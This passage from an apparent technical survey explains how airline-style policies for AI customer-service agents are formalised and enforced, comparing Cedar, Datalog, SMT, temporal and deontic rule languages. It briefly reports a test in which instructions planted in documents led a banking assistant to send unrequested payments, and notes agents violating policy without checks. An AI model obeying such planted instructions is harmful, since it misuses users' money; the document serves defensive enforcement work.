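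The fact "the user agreed" is incomplete unless its definition specifies what the user agreed to and how long the agreement lasts. In the airline rules of Palumbo and colleagues, any earlier confirmation can make `UserConfirmed` true, and the rules do not tie it to the latest message or to a particular reservation. A customer who had agreed to buy one ticket could therefore count as having agreed to cancel another. *NOMOS* requires a new confirmation for each change, including a retry after a failed change.

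The definition of confirmation has a large effect on how often an agent appears to break the rules. Yu and colleagues ran an agent on the airline tasks without their checks. Of the calls that would change the database, 66.3% violated the policy if every change needed its own yes, and 36.8% did if one yes could cover several changes announced together. In the example, `confirmed(a, t)` takes the proposed action as an argument, so agreement to cancel one booking does not carry over to another. The airline can still let one answer confirm two cancellations if the agent listed both.

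The fact "the user gave illness as the reason" is difficult to define because customers can reword their reasons. Palumbo and colleagues describe a test in which a customer first says that she booked by accident and then calls it a change of plans to get around the refusal. Insurance in this policy covers only health and weather, so neither reason satisfies a rule that requires a covered one. A rule that lists unacceptable reasons could miss the new wording. Neither rule helps if the customer switches to illness after learning what the insurance covers. But `stated_reason(b, t)` preserves both answers, so the airline can decide whether the earlier or the later one counts.

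A confirmation button is the most reliable way to record agreement. Fixed code takes the booking and the action from the proposed tool call, displays them and stores the click. This supplies both `details_listed` and `confirmed` without interpreting language. But a button does not work over the phone, and customers may click without reading. A menu could collect the reason in the same way, but it would show every customer which answers are available.

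Pattern matching searches messages for fixed words. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but a search for "yes" misses "sure, go ahead" and accepts "yes, but not the return flight". Yu and colleagues used patterns to decide whether the user of a banking assistant had requested a change. The patterns allowed most changes if the user's messages contained a verb such as "update" or "pay", even though the verb doesn't show which change the user wanted. They allowed a payment if the user had named the recipient or if the recipient was already in the user's payment history. When the researchers planted hostile instructions in material that the assistant read, it sent unrequested payments to known recipients in 8 of 288 runs.

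A language model can handle wording that no pattern covers. Winston and colleagues use GPT-4o to fill in every value the solver needs, including timestamps, from the conversation and the tool arguments. Palumbo and colleagues also let rules call a model, but they describe such checks as "inherently probabilistic" and leave their error rate under attack as an open question. A model is less likely to make mistakes when it answers a narrow question with a fixed set of answers. To classify the customer's reason, for example, it could choose between health, weather, other and none. Showing it only the customer's messages would also keep text planted in documents out of its input.

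### How reading errors add up

There is little evidence on how accurately models extract such facts. Winston and colleagues do not report accuracy for this step. With their checker in place, 29% of the agent's calls to change the database were still invalid, but they do not separate the invalid calls caused by misread facts from those caused by faulty rules.

The closest measurement comes from Yu and colleagues. For each of 160 calls that would change the database, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the relevant clauses and the preceding conversation, and asked whether the call complied. They then compared its verdicts with those of a hand-written checker and traced the disagreements back to the tool results. In 30 cases, the model was wrong about something that could be determined from the transcript. It placed four bookings outside the 24-hour window, although the customers had made them 23 hours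 earlier. In seven other cases, it objected that nobody had ruled out that part of the trip had already been flown, although every flight was still in the future. Code could have computed both facts from the booking record.

The model misjudged 30 of the 160 calls, or nearly one in five. This rate does not measure how accurately it extracts facts, because the sample deliberately mixed violations with clean calls and the model judged whole calls instead of single facts. The hand-written checker was also wrong in three cases because two of its predicates were incomplete. One allowed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. Such a fault affects every similar call until somebody finds it, but a single correction then removes it.

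Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, provide indirect evidence. They had a model write a factual record of each conversation, then checked policies against that record alone. For τ-bench policies that ban a single action, such as cancelling a reservation, a list of tool calls extracted by fixed code gave better results than the model's records. This comparison was biased towards the code, because in half of the conversations the code could read tool calls that were missing from the model's input. The model's records also tended to miss evidence in long tool outputs and message contents.

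Even a small error rate matters when a decision depends on several facts. Suppose that a model reads each of four facts correctly 97% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that its errors are independent. The chance that all four are correct is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

so about 11.5% of decisions would rest on at least one wrong fact. To get all four right 99% of the time, the model would need to read each one correctly about 99.75% of the time. Dropping the assumption of independence can help, but it can't make things much worse. If the errors always occurred together, all four facts would be right 97% of the time, and if no two ever coincided, 88%.

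The effect of these errors depends on how the rule combines the facts. If all four must be true, the checker would wrongly refuse 11.5% of the customers who meet every condition. A request that fails exactly one condition would pass only if the model misread that fact and read the other three correctly, which happens 0.03 × 0.97³ ≈ 2.7% of the time. Rule 2 has the opposite problem, because any one of its four grounds is enough. If a model read all four, a booking that met none would appear to meet at least one 11.5% of the time.

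This is a strong reason to have code read any facts that are in the records. A cancellation in the table then depends on at most three facts that a model has to read: the stated reason, whether the agent listed the details and whether the customer agreed. At 97% accuracy each, all three would be right 91.3% of the time. A confirmation button removes the last two. The stated reason matters only if the booking is not recent, not in business class and not cancelled by the airline, so for many cancellations the model would then have nothing to read.

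## Choosing a formal language for the rules

Once the airline has declared its facts and actions, it needs a language for combining them into rules. The language determines which rules the airline can write, whether a check is certain to finish, and what a program can prove about the rules before any customer uses the system.

### Defining a chatbot or constraining one

*ADL* (Zeng and Yan, 2025) presents a declarative language with a different purpose, which is to let customer-service staff with little programming experience describe a whole chatbot. An ADL program lists agents of four types. Some answer questions from documents, some follow a prompt in plain English, some follow fixed steps, and some decide which other agent should respond. A companion system translates the program into Python.

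In one flight example, the cancellation agent consists of a description, a prompt and a list of tools, one of which starts a refund. Any rules about cancelling go into the prompt, where nothing enforces them. An agent with fixed steps is stricter, but a language model can still choose between branches by evaluating a condition written in plain English.

An ADL program determines what the chatbot does next, while a policy determines only whether a proposed action may go ahead, whichever model or framework proposed it. The two can work together, as *Modeling and enforcing access control policies in conversational user interfaces* (Planas, Martínez and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates with a chatbot for an online shop. A state machine defines the possible conversations, and separate rules specify which requests each role may make, which states it may reach and which transitions it may follow.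 For example, anonymous visitors can search for products, but only employees can update the catalogue. An agent built on a large language model has no such states, so its policy has to refer to tool calls and messages instead.

### Authorisation rules

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for deciding who may do what to which resource. Rules 2 and 3 of the airline example look like this in Cedar:

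```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when {
  context.hoursSinceBooking < 24 ||
  resource.airlineCancelled ||
  resource.cabin == "business" ||
  (resource.insured &&
   ["health", "weather"].contains(context.statedReason))
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { resource.legsFlown > 0 };
```

The first word of each rule gives its effect. The parentheses contain its scope, which covers any principal (here the customer) and any resource (here a booking), but only the action of cancelling. The conditions follow `when`, with `||` for "or" and `&&` for "and". The first three grounds for cancelling are a recent booking, a flight cancelled by the airline and a business cabin. The last two lines of the condition form a single ground, which requires both insurance and a covered reason. Values under `resource` describe the booking, and those under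 `context` describe the request. The second rule forbids cancelling when the passenger has flown at least one leg.

The Cedar engine finds the rules that a request satisfies. It returns Allow if they include at least one `permit` and no `forbid`, and Deny otherwise. One `forbid` therefore overrides any number of `permit` rules, an arrangement called deny-overrides. Cedar's documentation calls a refusal for lack of any `permit` an implicit deny and a refusal by a `forbid` rule an explicit deny.

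A rule can also state exceptions with `unless`. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to controlling agents' tool calls, warns that an exception to a prohibition does not grant permission. If the airline forbade cancelling "unless the cabin is business", the ban would not apply to business passengers, but they would still need a `permit` rule that allowed them to cancel.

Cedar has no general loops and its rules have no side effects, so every check finishes and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Cutler and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove Cedar's deny-overrides and default-deny properties, and found several bugs in their design in the process.

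Two tools can check the rules statically. A validator compares them with a declared schema and reports misspelled attributes, mismatched types and rules that can never apply. The other tool translates the rules into constraints for an SMT solver, which can decide whether two rule sets allow the same requests and produce a counterexample if they do not. In trials by Cutler and colleagues, such solver checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average. AWS's guide states a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for an amount below 500. The validator alone would miss an error like this because both versions have the right types.

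Cedar's main limitation for conversations is that it evaluates each request separately and keeps no state between requests. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) encountered this in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, when they had a language model write Cedar rules for the medical policy that Hong and colleagues had generated. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before adding to the medical record. The Cedar rule for this reads a single field, `pending_write_confirmed`, which ordinary code sets after checking the earlier messages. Cedar's analysis covers the rule but not that code, which is harder to get right.

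The same rule set also changes the default without altering the engine. Its first rule permits every action and all the others are prohibitions, so an action nobody thought of is allowed. Mondl and colleagues' rules could stop tool calls but not anything the agent merely said. Cedar's grammar doesn't require this limit. If the airline holds back each draft message until the checker approves it, `send(m)` can be an action like any other.

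Cedar has no way to require an action. It can stop the agent from cancelling, but it cannot oblige the agent to explain why.

### Datalog

Datalog is an older language that researchers developed for querying databases. Palumbo and colleagues use it for the policies in their enforcement system, FORGE. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left, the sign `:-`, which means "if", and conditions on the right with commas for "and". The cancellation rules become:

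```
Ground(b) :- HoursSinceBooking(b, h), h < 24.
Ground(b) :- AirlineCancelled(b).
Ground(b) :- Cabin(b, "business").
Ground(b) :- Insured(b), StatedReason(b, r), Covered(r).
Allow(a)  :- Cancel(a, b), Ground(b).
Deny(a)   :- Cancel(a, b), Flown(b).
```

The first four lines have the same conclusion, so booking `b` has a ground for cancellation if any one of them applies. The fourth looks up the stated reason `r` and tests whether the insurance covers it. The fifth line allows action `a` if `a` would cancel a booking that has a ground, and the last denies `a` if the passenger has flown a leg. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission, but whoever deploys FORGE chooses what happens when the rules derive neither.

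Datalog can also follow a chain of any length, which the five rules do not need. Suppose the airline decides that rebooking a ticket does not restart the 24 hours. A ticket may have replaced another ticket that itself replaced a third, so the checker has to find the original:

```
Replacement(b) :- Replaces(b, p).
Origin(b, b)   :- Booking(b), not Replacement(b).
Origin(b, o)   :- Replaces(b, p), Origin(p, o).
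```

The first line marks every booking that replaced an earlier one. The second makes any other booking its own origin. The third gives a booking that replaced `p` the same origin as `p`, and it is recursive because `Origin` appears on both sides. The first ground in rule 2 would then measure the hours since the origin. Palumbo and colleagues use recursion in the same way to trace what influenced an action.

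The language must restrict the use of `not`. Otherwise, the rules "allow if not denied" and "deny if not allowed" would together have two equally good answers, allow or deny. Stratified negation prevents such circles by letting a rule negate a predicate only if the engine can work out that predicate completely beforehand, as it can with `Replacement` before it starts on `Origin`.

Evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts, because there are only finitely many conclusions to derive. Even if faulty data showed two bookings replacing each other, the engine would stop. It would find no origin for either booking, and therefore no recent booking. For a fixed policy, evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including classifiers, but termination is not guaranteed for those calls, since a function can hang or keep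 generating new values.

Palumbo and colleagues list static checks for contradictions between `Allow` and `Deny`, for redundant rules and for the conditions under which a rule set would block an action. They acknowledge that these checks are not always complete for recursive policies. No algorithm can decide in general whether two recursive Datalog programs always give the same answers, so including the recursive rebooking rule would weaken the analysis of the airline's policy.

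### One request, different verdicts

The same written rules can produce opposite decisions depending on three easily overlooked settings. For example, a passenger with a business-class return ticket has flown the outward leg and asks the agent to cancel the rest. The checker should refuse the request under rule 3.

| Facts the checker has | Setting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Business class, one leg flown | Prohibitions override permissions | Deny |
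| Business class, one leg flown | Permissions override prohibitions | Allow |
| Business class only | Missing facts count as false; rule 3 bans cancelling if "flown" is true | Allow |
| Business class only | Missing facts count as false; rule 3 bans cancelling unless "unflown" is true | Deny |
| Neither fact | Rule 3 as a ban on "flown"; the default decision is Deny | Deny |
| Neither fact | Rule 3 as a ban on "flown"; the default decision is Allow | Allow |

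The first two rows differ only in which kind of rule wins a conflict. Deny-overrides is common but not universal. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service that also uses Cedar conditions, but in which a configured priority determines whether a prohibition wins.

The middle rows depend on Datalog's closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false. If the flight status lookup times out, business class is enough to allow the cancellation unless rule 3 requires evidence that the ticket is unflown.

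When neither fact is available, no rule applies and the policy falls back on its default. Denying by default makes sense for tools that change a booking but would be impractical for messages, because nobody can list every sentence the agent may write.

Cedar handles the missing fact differently but reaches the same wrong verdict. Reading `resource.legsFlown` from a booking without that attribute causes an error, and the engine skips any rule that produces one, prohibitions included. Cedar's documentation defends this choice by pointing out that otherwise a single faulty rule added to a hundred working ones could suddenly block every request. It also returns the errors with the decision, so the airline's software can refuse the action when it finds one. A safer version of the prohibition replaces its last line with:

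```
unless { resource has legsFlown && resource.legsFlown == 0 };
```

If the attribute is missing, `has` returns false, so the exception does not apply and the prohibition stands. The more obvious repair, `when { resource has legsFlown && resource.legsFlown > 0 }`, removes the error and passes validation, but it still allows the cancellation in that case.

### SMT constraints

Instead of counting missing facts as false, an SMT solver looks for values that would fit the constraints. The cancellation condition in SMT-LIB, the common input language of such solvers, is:

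```
(declare-const hours Real)
(declare-const legs_flown Int)
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(declare-const business Bool)
(declare-const insured_reason Bool)

(assert (>= legs_flown 0))
(define-fun may_cancel () Bool
  (and (= legs_flown 0)
       (or (< hours 24) airline_cancelled
           business insured_reason)))
```

The first five lines declare the facts with their types: a real number, a whole number and three true-or-false values. The `assert` line states that the number of legs flown can't be negative. Each operator comes before its arguments, so `(< hours 24)` means "hours is less than 24". The definition requires that no leg has been flown and at least one of the four grounds holds.

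To check a request, a program adds the known facts to the constraints and tests either whether `may_cancel` could be true or whether it could be false. For the business passenger whose flight status is missing, the solver can make it true by setting the number of legs to zero, and Winston and colleagues' checker allows a call on that basis. The solver can also make it false by setting the number to one. A strict checker therefore blocks the call, since it allows only calls that would comply under every possible value of the unknown facts. The two tests can lead to different decisions under the same constraints, so the airline has to specify which test to run as carefully as it specifies the rule.

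SMT suits rules that combine arithmetic with logic, such as a compensation cap of 100 dollars per passenger. It also permits the widest range of static checks, including whether two rules contradict each other, whether a rule ever makes a difference and whether a new version allows anything the old one did not. When the solver finds a problem, it can return the values that cause it.

Whether checking terminates depends on which constraints the rules use. True-or-false values and linear arithmetic, where unknowns are added and compared but not multiplied together, are decidable. This means a correct procedure always finishes, although it may take a long time. If the rules multiply unknown integers or make statements about "every booking", a solver may run indefinitely or stop without an answer. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation uses only decidable theories and avoids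 "every" statements.

SMT-LIB has no built-in way to express permissions, priorities, defaults or the order of messages. An author can encode all of these, for example by numbering the steps in a conversation, but the result is hard for the person who wrote the airline's policy to read.

### Temporal rules over traces

Temporal logic suits rules about the order of events, such as rule 4. It adds words such as "always" and "since" to ordinary logic and evaluates a formula at each step of the trace. The position in the trace takes the place of the time argument `t` in the airline's vocabulary. With `a` for a proposed change, rule 4 becomes:

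```
always ( run(a) implies
  before ( (not run(a) and not withdrawn(a))
           since (agreed(a) and once listed(a)) ) )
```

The first line applies the rule whenever the change runs. The word `before` moves the test back to the preceding step. The second and third lines require that the customer had agreed to this change by that step, and that since then the change had not run and the customer had not withdrawn the agreement. The condition `once listed(a)` requires that the agent had listed the details by the time the customer agreed. The customer must agree again before a second attempt, but the formula doesn't require the agent to list the details again.

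Checking this formula always terminates. After each event, a monitor updates a small record of whether the details have been listed and whether an unused agreement exists. Rules about the future are less convenient to check. If the agent must state the refund after cancelling, a monitor cannot report a violation while the conversation continues, because the agent may still state it. Runtime monitors therefore usually have a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false.

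*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) applied such monitoring to an earlier generation of chatbots, in which a classifier assigns each user message to one of a fixed list of intents and developers write the replies in advance. The test chatbot helped users arrange robots and tables on a simulated factory floor. One rule forbade placing an object where another already stood.

The rule is written in RML, a language for describing permitted sequences of events. It matches a request to add an object, stores the object's coordinates and matches the chatbot's confirmation. The rest of the conversation must then contain no further request for those coordinates and must satisfy the same rule. This recursion lets the monitor track any number of occupied positions, which plain temporal logic cannot do because its list of events is fixed. The printed rule has no case for removing an object,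 so it would keep rejecting a position after the user had cleared it.

RML's extra expressive power limits static checks. Given two rules in plain temporal logic, a program can decide whether any trace satisfies both. No algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars, the kind used to define programming languages, have a sequence in common, and RML can describe patterns that these grammars cannot.

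Gatti and colleagues left chatbots based on large language models for future work because these chatbots may have no intents for a monitor to read. For the airline, a temporal rule precisely checks the order of events such as `agreed(a)`, but it is only as reliable as the source of those events.

### Permissions, obligations and priorities

Authorisation languages decide whether an action may happen. A company's policy also contains duties, such as telling a customer why the agent has refused. Kagal and Finin, in *Modeling Conversation Policies using Permissions and Obligations*, treat both as rules about speech acts, which are utterances considered as actions, such as informing, agreeing or refusing. They use four kinds of rule: a permission, a prohibition, an obligation and a dispensation, which releases somebody from an obligation. In their notation, part of the airline's policy would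 be:

```
biz:   permission(A, cancel(A, B), business(B))
flown: prohibition(A, cancel(A, B), flown(B))
tell:  obligation(A, inform(A, C, refusal(B)),
         (received(request(C, A, cancel(B))), flown(B)),
         C, _)
overrides(flown, biz)
```

The capital letters stand for the agent, the booking and the customer. The rule `biz` permits the agent to cancel a business booking, and `flown` prohibits it from cancelling a flown one. The rule `tell` obliges the agent to inform the customer of the refusal if the customer has asked to cancel a flown booking. The `C` on its last line names the person the agent owes this duty to, and the blank is for a penalty. The final line gives the prohibition priority over the permission.

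An author can resolve conflicts by ranking individual rules, or by declaring that permissions always override prohibitions or the reverse. Kagal and Finin give the example of a department where students may not use the faculty printer but research assistants may. A student who is a research assistant can print if permissions override prohibitions, or if the author ranks that permission above the prohibition. Under deny-overrides, where prohibitions always override permissions, the author would have to write the exception into the prohibition.

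Kagal and Finin's main example comes from a 2004 news story in which the chief actuary of the American Medicare programme said he had been told not to answer questions from congressional Democrats about the cost of a bill. They model this as a standing obligation to agree to such questions and a temporary obligation to refuse them, with an `overrides` line in favour of the temporary one. The example fits awkwardly into their framework, which lists conflicts between permissions and prohibitions, obligations and prohibitions, and obligations and dispensations. Here two obligations conflict, because nobody can both agree to and refuse the same question. A checker would need an additional fact to detect that conflict.

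A choice between actions is also hard to express. An agent that has agreed to answer must send either the information or a notice of failure, but Kagal and Finin write this as two separate obligations, which, taken literally, require the agent to send both.

Kagal and Finin give no guarantee that reasoning terminates, because their engine runs on a general logic-programming system, where a recursive rule can loop. The engine answers questions about an agent's current permissions and obligations. It also supports one form of static analysis, in which it temporarily deletes a policy and tests whether an agent still has a given permission. The engine does not block anything itself, and Kagal and Finin expect a separate planning component to act on its answers.

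### Exceptions with "unless"

Written policies often state a general rule, then an exception, then an exception to the exception. Logicians call a condition that cancels or replaces a rule a defeater. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) presents a language built around defeaters, called SLEEC after the five adjectives in the title. One of its rules, for a firefighting drone, requires an alarm whenever the camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead. If the temperature is above 35 degrees, neither action is required, because a likely fire matters more than a bystander's privacy.

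The airline's rules on cancellation could take the same form, including the transfer to a human agent that the original policy requires after a flown leg:

```
when CancelRequested then CancelBooking
  unless noGround then ExplainRefusal
  unless legsFlown > 0 then TransferToHuman
```

The first line gives the rule's triggering event and the normal response. The second replaces this response with an explanation if none of the four grounds holds. The third replaces either response with a transfer if the passenger has flown a leg. When several defeaters apply, the last one takes precedence, so the business passenger who has flown a leg is transferred to a human.

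SLEEC also allows curly brackets to show which response a defeater modifies, and here they would change the outcome. If the author put brackets around `ExplainRefusal` and the line below it, the flown leg would matter only for passengers without a ground for cancellation. The business passenger has a ground, so the agent would cancel the booking.

A response can have a deadline and an alternative if the agent misses it, as in "SendSummary within 2 minutes otherwise TransferToHuman". Yaman and colleagues define the meaning of each rule by translating it into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that communicate and wait, in which an event marks each unit of time. Roughly, a rule becomes a process that waits for the trigger, reads the relevant values and then requires the response before the deadline. A program called a model checker can search these processes for rules that conflict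 or are redundant. The search terminates if the number of states is finite, though it can become very large.

The same program can verify an agent's design against the rules only if somebody has modelled that design. Yaman and colleagues had such models for a drone and for a robot that helps people dress. No comparable model exists for a large language model, so the airline could use SLEEC to examine its rules but would still need to check each conversation as it happens.

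SLEEC cannot directly express a permanent prohibition such as rule 3's "never", because a ban on an event must have a time limit. The cancellation rule above applies only after a customer makes a request, so it does not cover unrequested cancellations. SLEEC also assumes that every measured value is available on demand, so it cannot represent the missing flight status that changed the verdict in Datalog and Cedar.

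### The case for plain code

The airline could also write the rule in the programming language that its booking system already uses. In Python, the cancellation check takes a few lines:

```
def may_cancel(b, reason, now):
    if b.legs_flown != 0:
        return False
    return (now - b.created < timedelta(hours=24)
            or b.airline_cancelled
            or b.cabin == "business"
            or (b.insured and reason in {"health", "weather"}))
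```

The function takes the booking, the stated reason and the current time. It refuses immediately if the number of flown legs in the record is empty or anything other than zero. Otherwise it returns true if any of the four grounds holds. Developers can read and test this without learning anything new, and the code has direct access to the database and the whole trace. In Hong and colleagues' study, simple checks of tool calls were enough for most of the enforceable requirements. A dedicated language still needs some code alongside it, such as the code that prepares the fields in Mondl and colleagues' work.

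Cutler and colleagues make three arguments against keeping access rules in application code. Programmers easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, and such mistakes account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. Auditors have to read the code to find out what the application permits. Changing a rule also means changing the software, sometimes in several places.

These arguments are weaker for one short function than for a large application, and an airline can keep all its checks in one file. The more lasting advantage of a dedicated language is that tools can analyze its rules. A tool could translate the function above into SMT constraints, but a developer could later add a loop or a call to another service, and then no general method could compare the old version with the new. Cedar can guarantee that its policies are analyzable because the language excludes such features.

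Plain code is the sensible choice for a handful of rules that one team maintains. A dedicated language becomes worthwhile when several tools share the rules, compliance staff need to read them, or the rules change more often than the software.

### Matching rules to languages

| Kind of rule | Airline example | Suitable language |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on one action | Rules 2 and 3 | Cedar, Datalog or plain code |
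| Chain of unknown length | A rebooked ticket keeps its original date | Datalog with recursion |
| Arithmetic with unknown values | Compensation cap when the number of passengers is missing | SMT constraints |
| Order of events | Rules 1 and 4 | Temporal rules, or Cedar with facts that code computes from the trace |
| Duty to say or do something | Tell the customer why the agent refused | Obligations, or SLEEC if there is a deadline |
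| Exceptions to exceptions | Refuse without a ground, but transfer after a flown leg | SLEEC, or explicit priorities |
| Ban on a kind of message | Rule 5 | Any language that can block `send(m)`, with a model to classify the draft |

The airline can write all five rules in a single language, either Cedar or Datalog without recursion, if ordinary code first works out from the trace whether the customer has proved their identity and agreed to the listed details. A model still has to supply the facts for rule 5. Duties are the only kind of rule in the table that such a system could not enforce, because it can block a wrong action but cannot make the agent perform a missing one.

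## Translating written rules into formal ones

Once the airline has a vocabulary and a language, someone has to turn each clause of the policy into a formal rule. A parser will catch a misspelled name, but it will not detect a valid rule that means something different from its clause. The procedure below therefore records the clause each rule came from, so that a person can compare the two.

### From clause to rule

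The translator first numbers the clauses, because every later step uses the numbers. Each requirement gets one number, and alternatives within it get letters, so the four grounds in rule 2 become 2a to 2d. Background sentences get numbers too, with a note that they need no rule. Without a fixed list, nobody can say how much of a policy the rules cover. For example, Mondl and colleagues say the medical policy they translated has 88 rules, but a comment in their rule file gives a count of 56 bullets.

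The author then drafts a formal rule for each clause, using only declared predicates and adding any that the vocabulary lacks.

Each rule also needs a link to its clause. In Cedar, an author can attach the link as an annotation, which has no effect on the decision:

```
@id("no_cancel_after_flown_leg")
@source("airline policy, clause 3")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
unless { resource has legsFlown && resource.legsFlown == 0 };
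```

Mondl and colleagues tag their rules in this way. Comments in their files also list the clauses that have no rule and explain why, usually because the clause concerns the agent's wording. When a rule blocks the agent's call, the link leads to the clause behind that rule. When the airline changes a clause, the link shows which rules to revise.

Testing means running the draft on cases whose right answer a person has worked out from the text. Eight cases go a long way for rules 2 and 3:

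| Age of booking | Other facts | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | Economy, uninsured | Allow |
| 24 hours | Economy, uninsured | Refuse |
| 30 hours | Economy, uninsured | Refuse |
| 30 hours | Business class | Allow |
| 30 hours | Airline cancelled the flight | Allow |
| 30 hours | Insured, customer is ill | Allow |
| 30 hours | Insured, change of plans | Refuse |
| 2 hours | Business class, one leg flown | Refuse |

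Each ground appears alone in one case, so a rule that omits a ground will wrongly refuse a customer. The second case tests the exact limit, where `<` and `<=` give different results.

Finally, somebody who knows the policy, and who preferably did not write the rule, compares every clause with its rule. The reviewer also looks for clauses that have no rule and for rules that don't correspond to any clause.

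### Clause coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE system can enforce Datalog rules that a language model has translated from prose, but they warn that such a translation carries no formal guarantee. The model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the text does not support, or get a condition wrong. They therefore check the translation for coverage and faithfulness. For coverage, they check whether each relevant requirement has at least one formal rule representing it, and clause coverage is the share of requirements that do. For faithfulness, they check whether each rule is justified by the requirements it is supposed to encode.

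One of their examples passes both checks easily. The written requirement forbids sending information to an external recipient if untrusted input influenced the message and the message carries sensitive data. The rule is:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The three predicates match the three conditions, and the clause's ban becomes a denial.

However, a rule can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose the only formal rule for clause 2 is "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the agent may cancel it". The clause counts as covered because it has a rule, and it justifies the rule because the airline allows such cancellations. But the rule omits the word "only", so it forbids none of the cancellations the clause was meant to prevent. The rule is underconstrained, meaning that it permits cases its written source was meant to rule out.

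The two checks miss this because neither compares all the cases the clause allows with all the cases the rule allows. A stricter reviewer who counted conditions instead of clauses might notice that three of the four grounds are missing, but adding them would still leave out the word "only", which limits the clause to those four grounds.

Checking one rule at a time can also miss gaps between rules. One airline rule from Palumbo and colleagues denies a cancellation if the customer's reason amounts to her own mistake, the agent has retrieved the booking and the booking has no ground for cancellation. The policy text justifies that denial, but the rule alone would not stop the agent from cancelling for a customer who gave no reason. Whether the agent can cancel in that case depends on the other rules.

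Clause coverage also differs from case coverage, which counts decision points in conversations, because one missing clause may govern a large share of the calls.

### Four attempts at the airline policy

Winston and colleagues ran into underconstrained rules when they translated τ²-bench's 1,242-word airline policy into SMT constraints. They tried four methods, each with more help than the last.

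The first attempt used Proof-of-Thought, an existing framework in which a language model writes SMT-LIB code and a solver runs it. On a realistic policy, the model repeatedly wrote code with syntax errors, undefined symbols and unfinished rules.

In the second attempt, they returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could repair the code. The resulting code was syntactically correct, and the model did better writing Python that calls the solver than writing SMT-LIB directly. But the whole policy had shrunk to 50 or 60 lines, with many essential constraints missing. The repair loop could not detect these omissions because a missing rule produces no error message.

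They then used the Automated Reasoning tool in Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models. It produced about 600 lines, and a language model judge estimated the coverage at around 95%, but many of the rules were underconstrained. The cancellation rule allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking without forbidding later ones, so the solver let through calls that the policy prohibits.

For the fourth version, Winston and colleagues used the Bedrock tool with instructions that stressed tight constraints, then revised the result by hand. They defined missing variables, added conversions for timestamps, simplified declarations and repaired underconstrained implications that they had found by running the benchmark. This was a practical way to find errors, but they evaluated the finished checker on the same benchmark, so the encoding may suit its 50 tasks better than it would suit new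 requests.

The 95% figure is best read as an estimate of clause coverage. A model produced it, not a person, but even a perfectly accurate judge of coverage could have given this encoding the same figure.

### How a 30-hour-old booking gets through

In simplified form, the faulty rule is:

```
(declare-const may_cancel Bool)
(assert (=> (< hours 24) may_cancel))
```

The second line asserts that "hours is less than 24" implies `may_cancel`. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false:

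| `hours` | `may_cancel` | Is the implication true? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | true | Yes |
| 20 | false | No |
| 30 | true | Yes |
| 30 | false | Yes |

The rule forces `may_cancel` to be true for a 20-hour-old booking but leaves it free to be true or false for a 30-hour-old one. When the agent proposes to cancel the 30-hour-old booking, the checker adds two constraints, `(= hours 30)` and `may_cancel`, and uses the solver to test whether they and the rule can all be true together. The third row of the table shows that they can, so the call goes ahead.

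The obvious repair is to make the rule work in both directions:

```
(assert (= may_cancel (< hours 24)))
```

Between two true-or-false values, `=` means "if and only if". This version blocks the 30-hour-old booking, but it also blocks a 30-hour-old booking in business class, which the airline allows. Adding a second two-way rule for business class doesn't fix this, because the two rules can conflict. For a 20-hour-old economy booking, the first rule requires `may_cancel` to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the solver finds no solution and blocks a legitimate cancellation.

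All the grounds therefore have to be in a single two-way rule, together with the ban on cancelling flown bookings from rule 3:

```
(assert (= may_cancel
  (and (= legs_flown 0)
       (or (< hours 24)
           airline_cancelled
           business
           insured_reason))))
```

If the booking is 30 hours old and no other ground holds, the right-hand side is false, so `may_cancel` must also be false. This conflicts with the checker's added constraint that `may_cancel` is true, so the checker blocks the call. This works only if the checker supplies a value for every ground, because the solver can assign any value to a missing one.

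The one-way version would have been correct in Cedar, or in Datalog with a default of Deny, because the default has the same effect as the missing "only". A strict SMT checker would also have blocked the 30-hour-old booking, but Winston and colleagues' checker allows anything the constraints don't rule out. A person or model translating a rule therefore has to know how the checker treats cases that the rule doesn't mention.

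Tests would have revealed the error only if they included forbidden cases. The faulty encoding, which uses a one-way implication for each ground, gives the right answer to all four "Allow" cases in the earlier table but also allows the three unflown bookings that it should refuse.

### What automation can take over

Researchers have automated different parts of the procedure. Their methods vary in what a program can establish about the result and in what a person still has to judge:

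| Method | What a program establishes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | Each record has the required fields and names its source | Whether the record matches the passage, and how to check it |
| Generation with critics | The rules parse, fit the vocabulary and pass some logical checks | Whether each rule matches its clause |
| Guard code with tests | The code passes its tests | Whether the tests match the policy and include enough cases |
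| Round-trip translation | Two translations of a rule are logically equivalent | Whether both contain the same mistake |
| Proof against a specification | The checker agrees with the specification in every case | Whether the specification matches the policy |

### Finding the clauses

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) automates the first steps of the procedure for long regulatory documents. A program splits a document into paragraphs and can use cues such as "must", exceptions and deadlines to pick out likely rules. A language model then writes each rule as a structured record with fields for who it applies to, its conditions, its exceptions and its source passage. A second model checks for problems such as an empty field or an exception that conflicts with the requirement, and a third makes small repairs.

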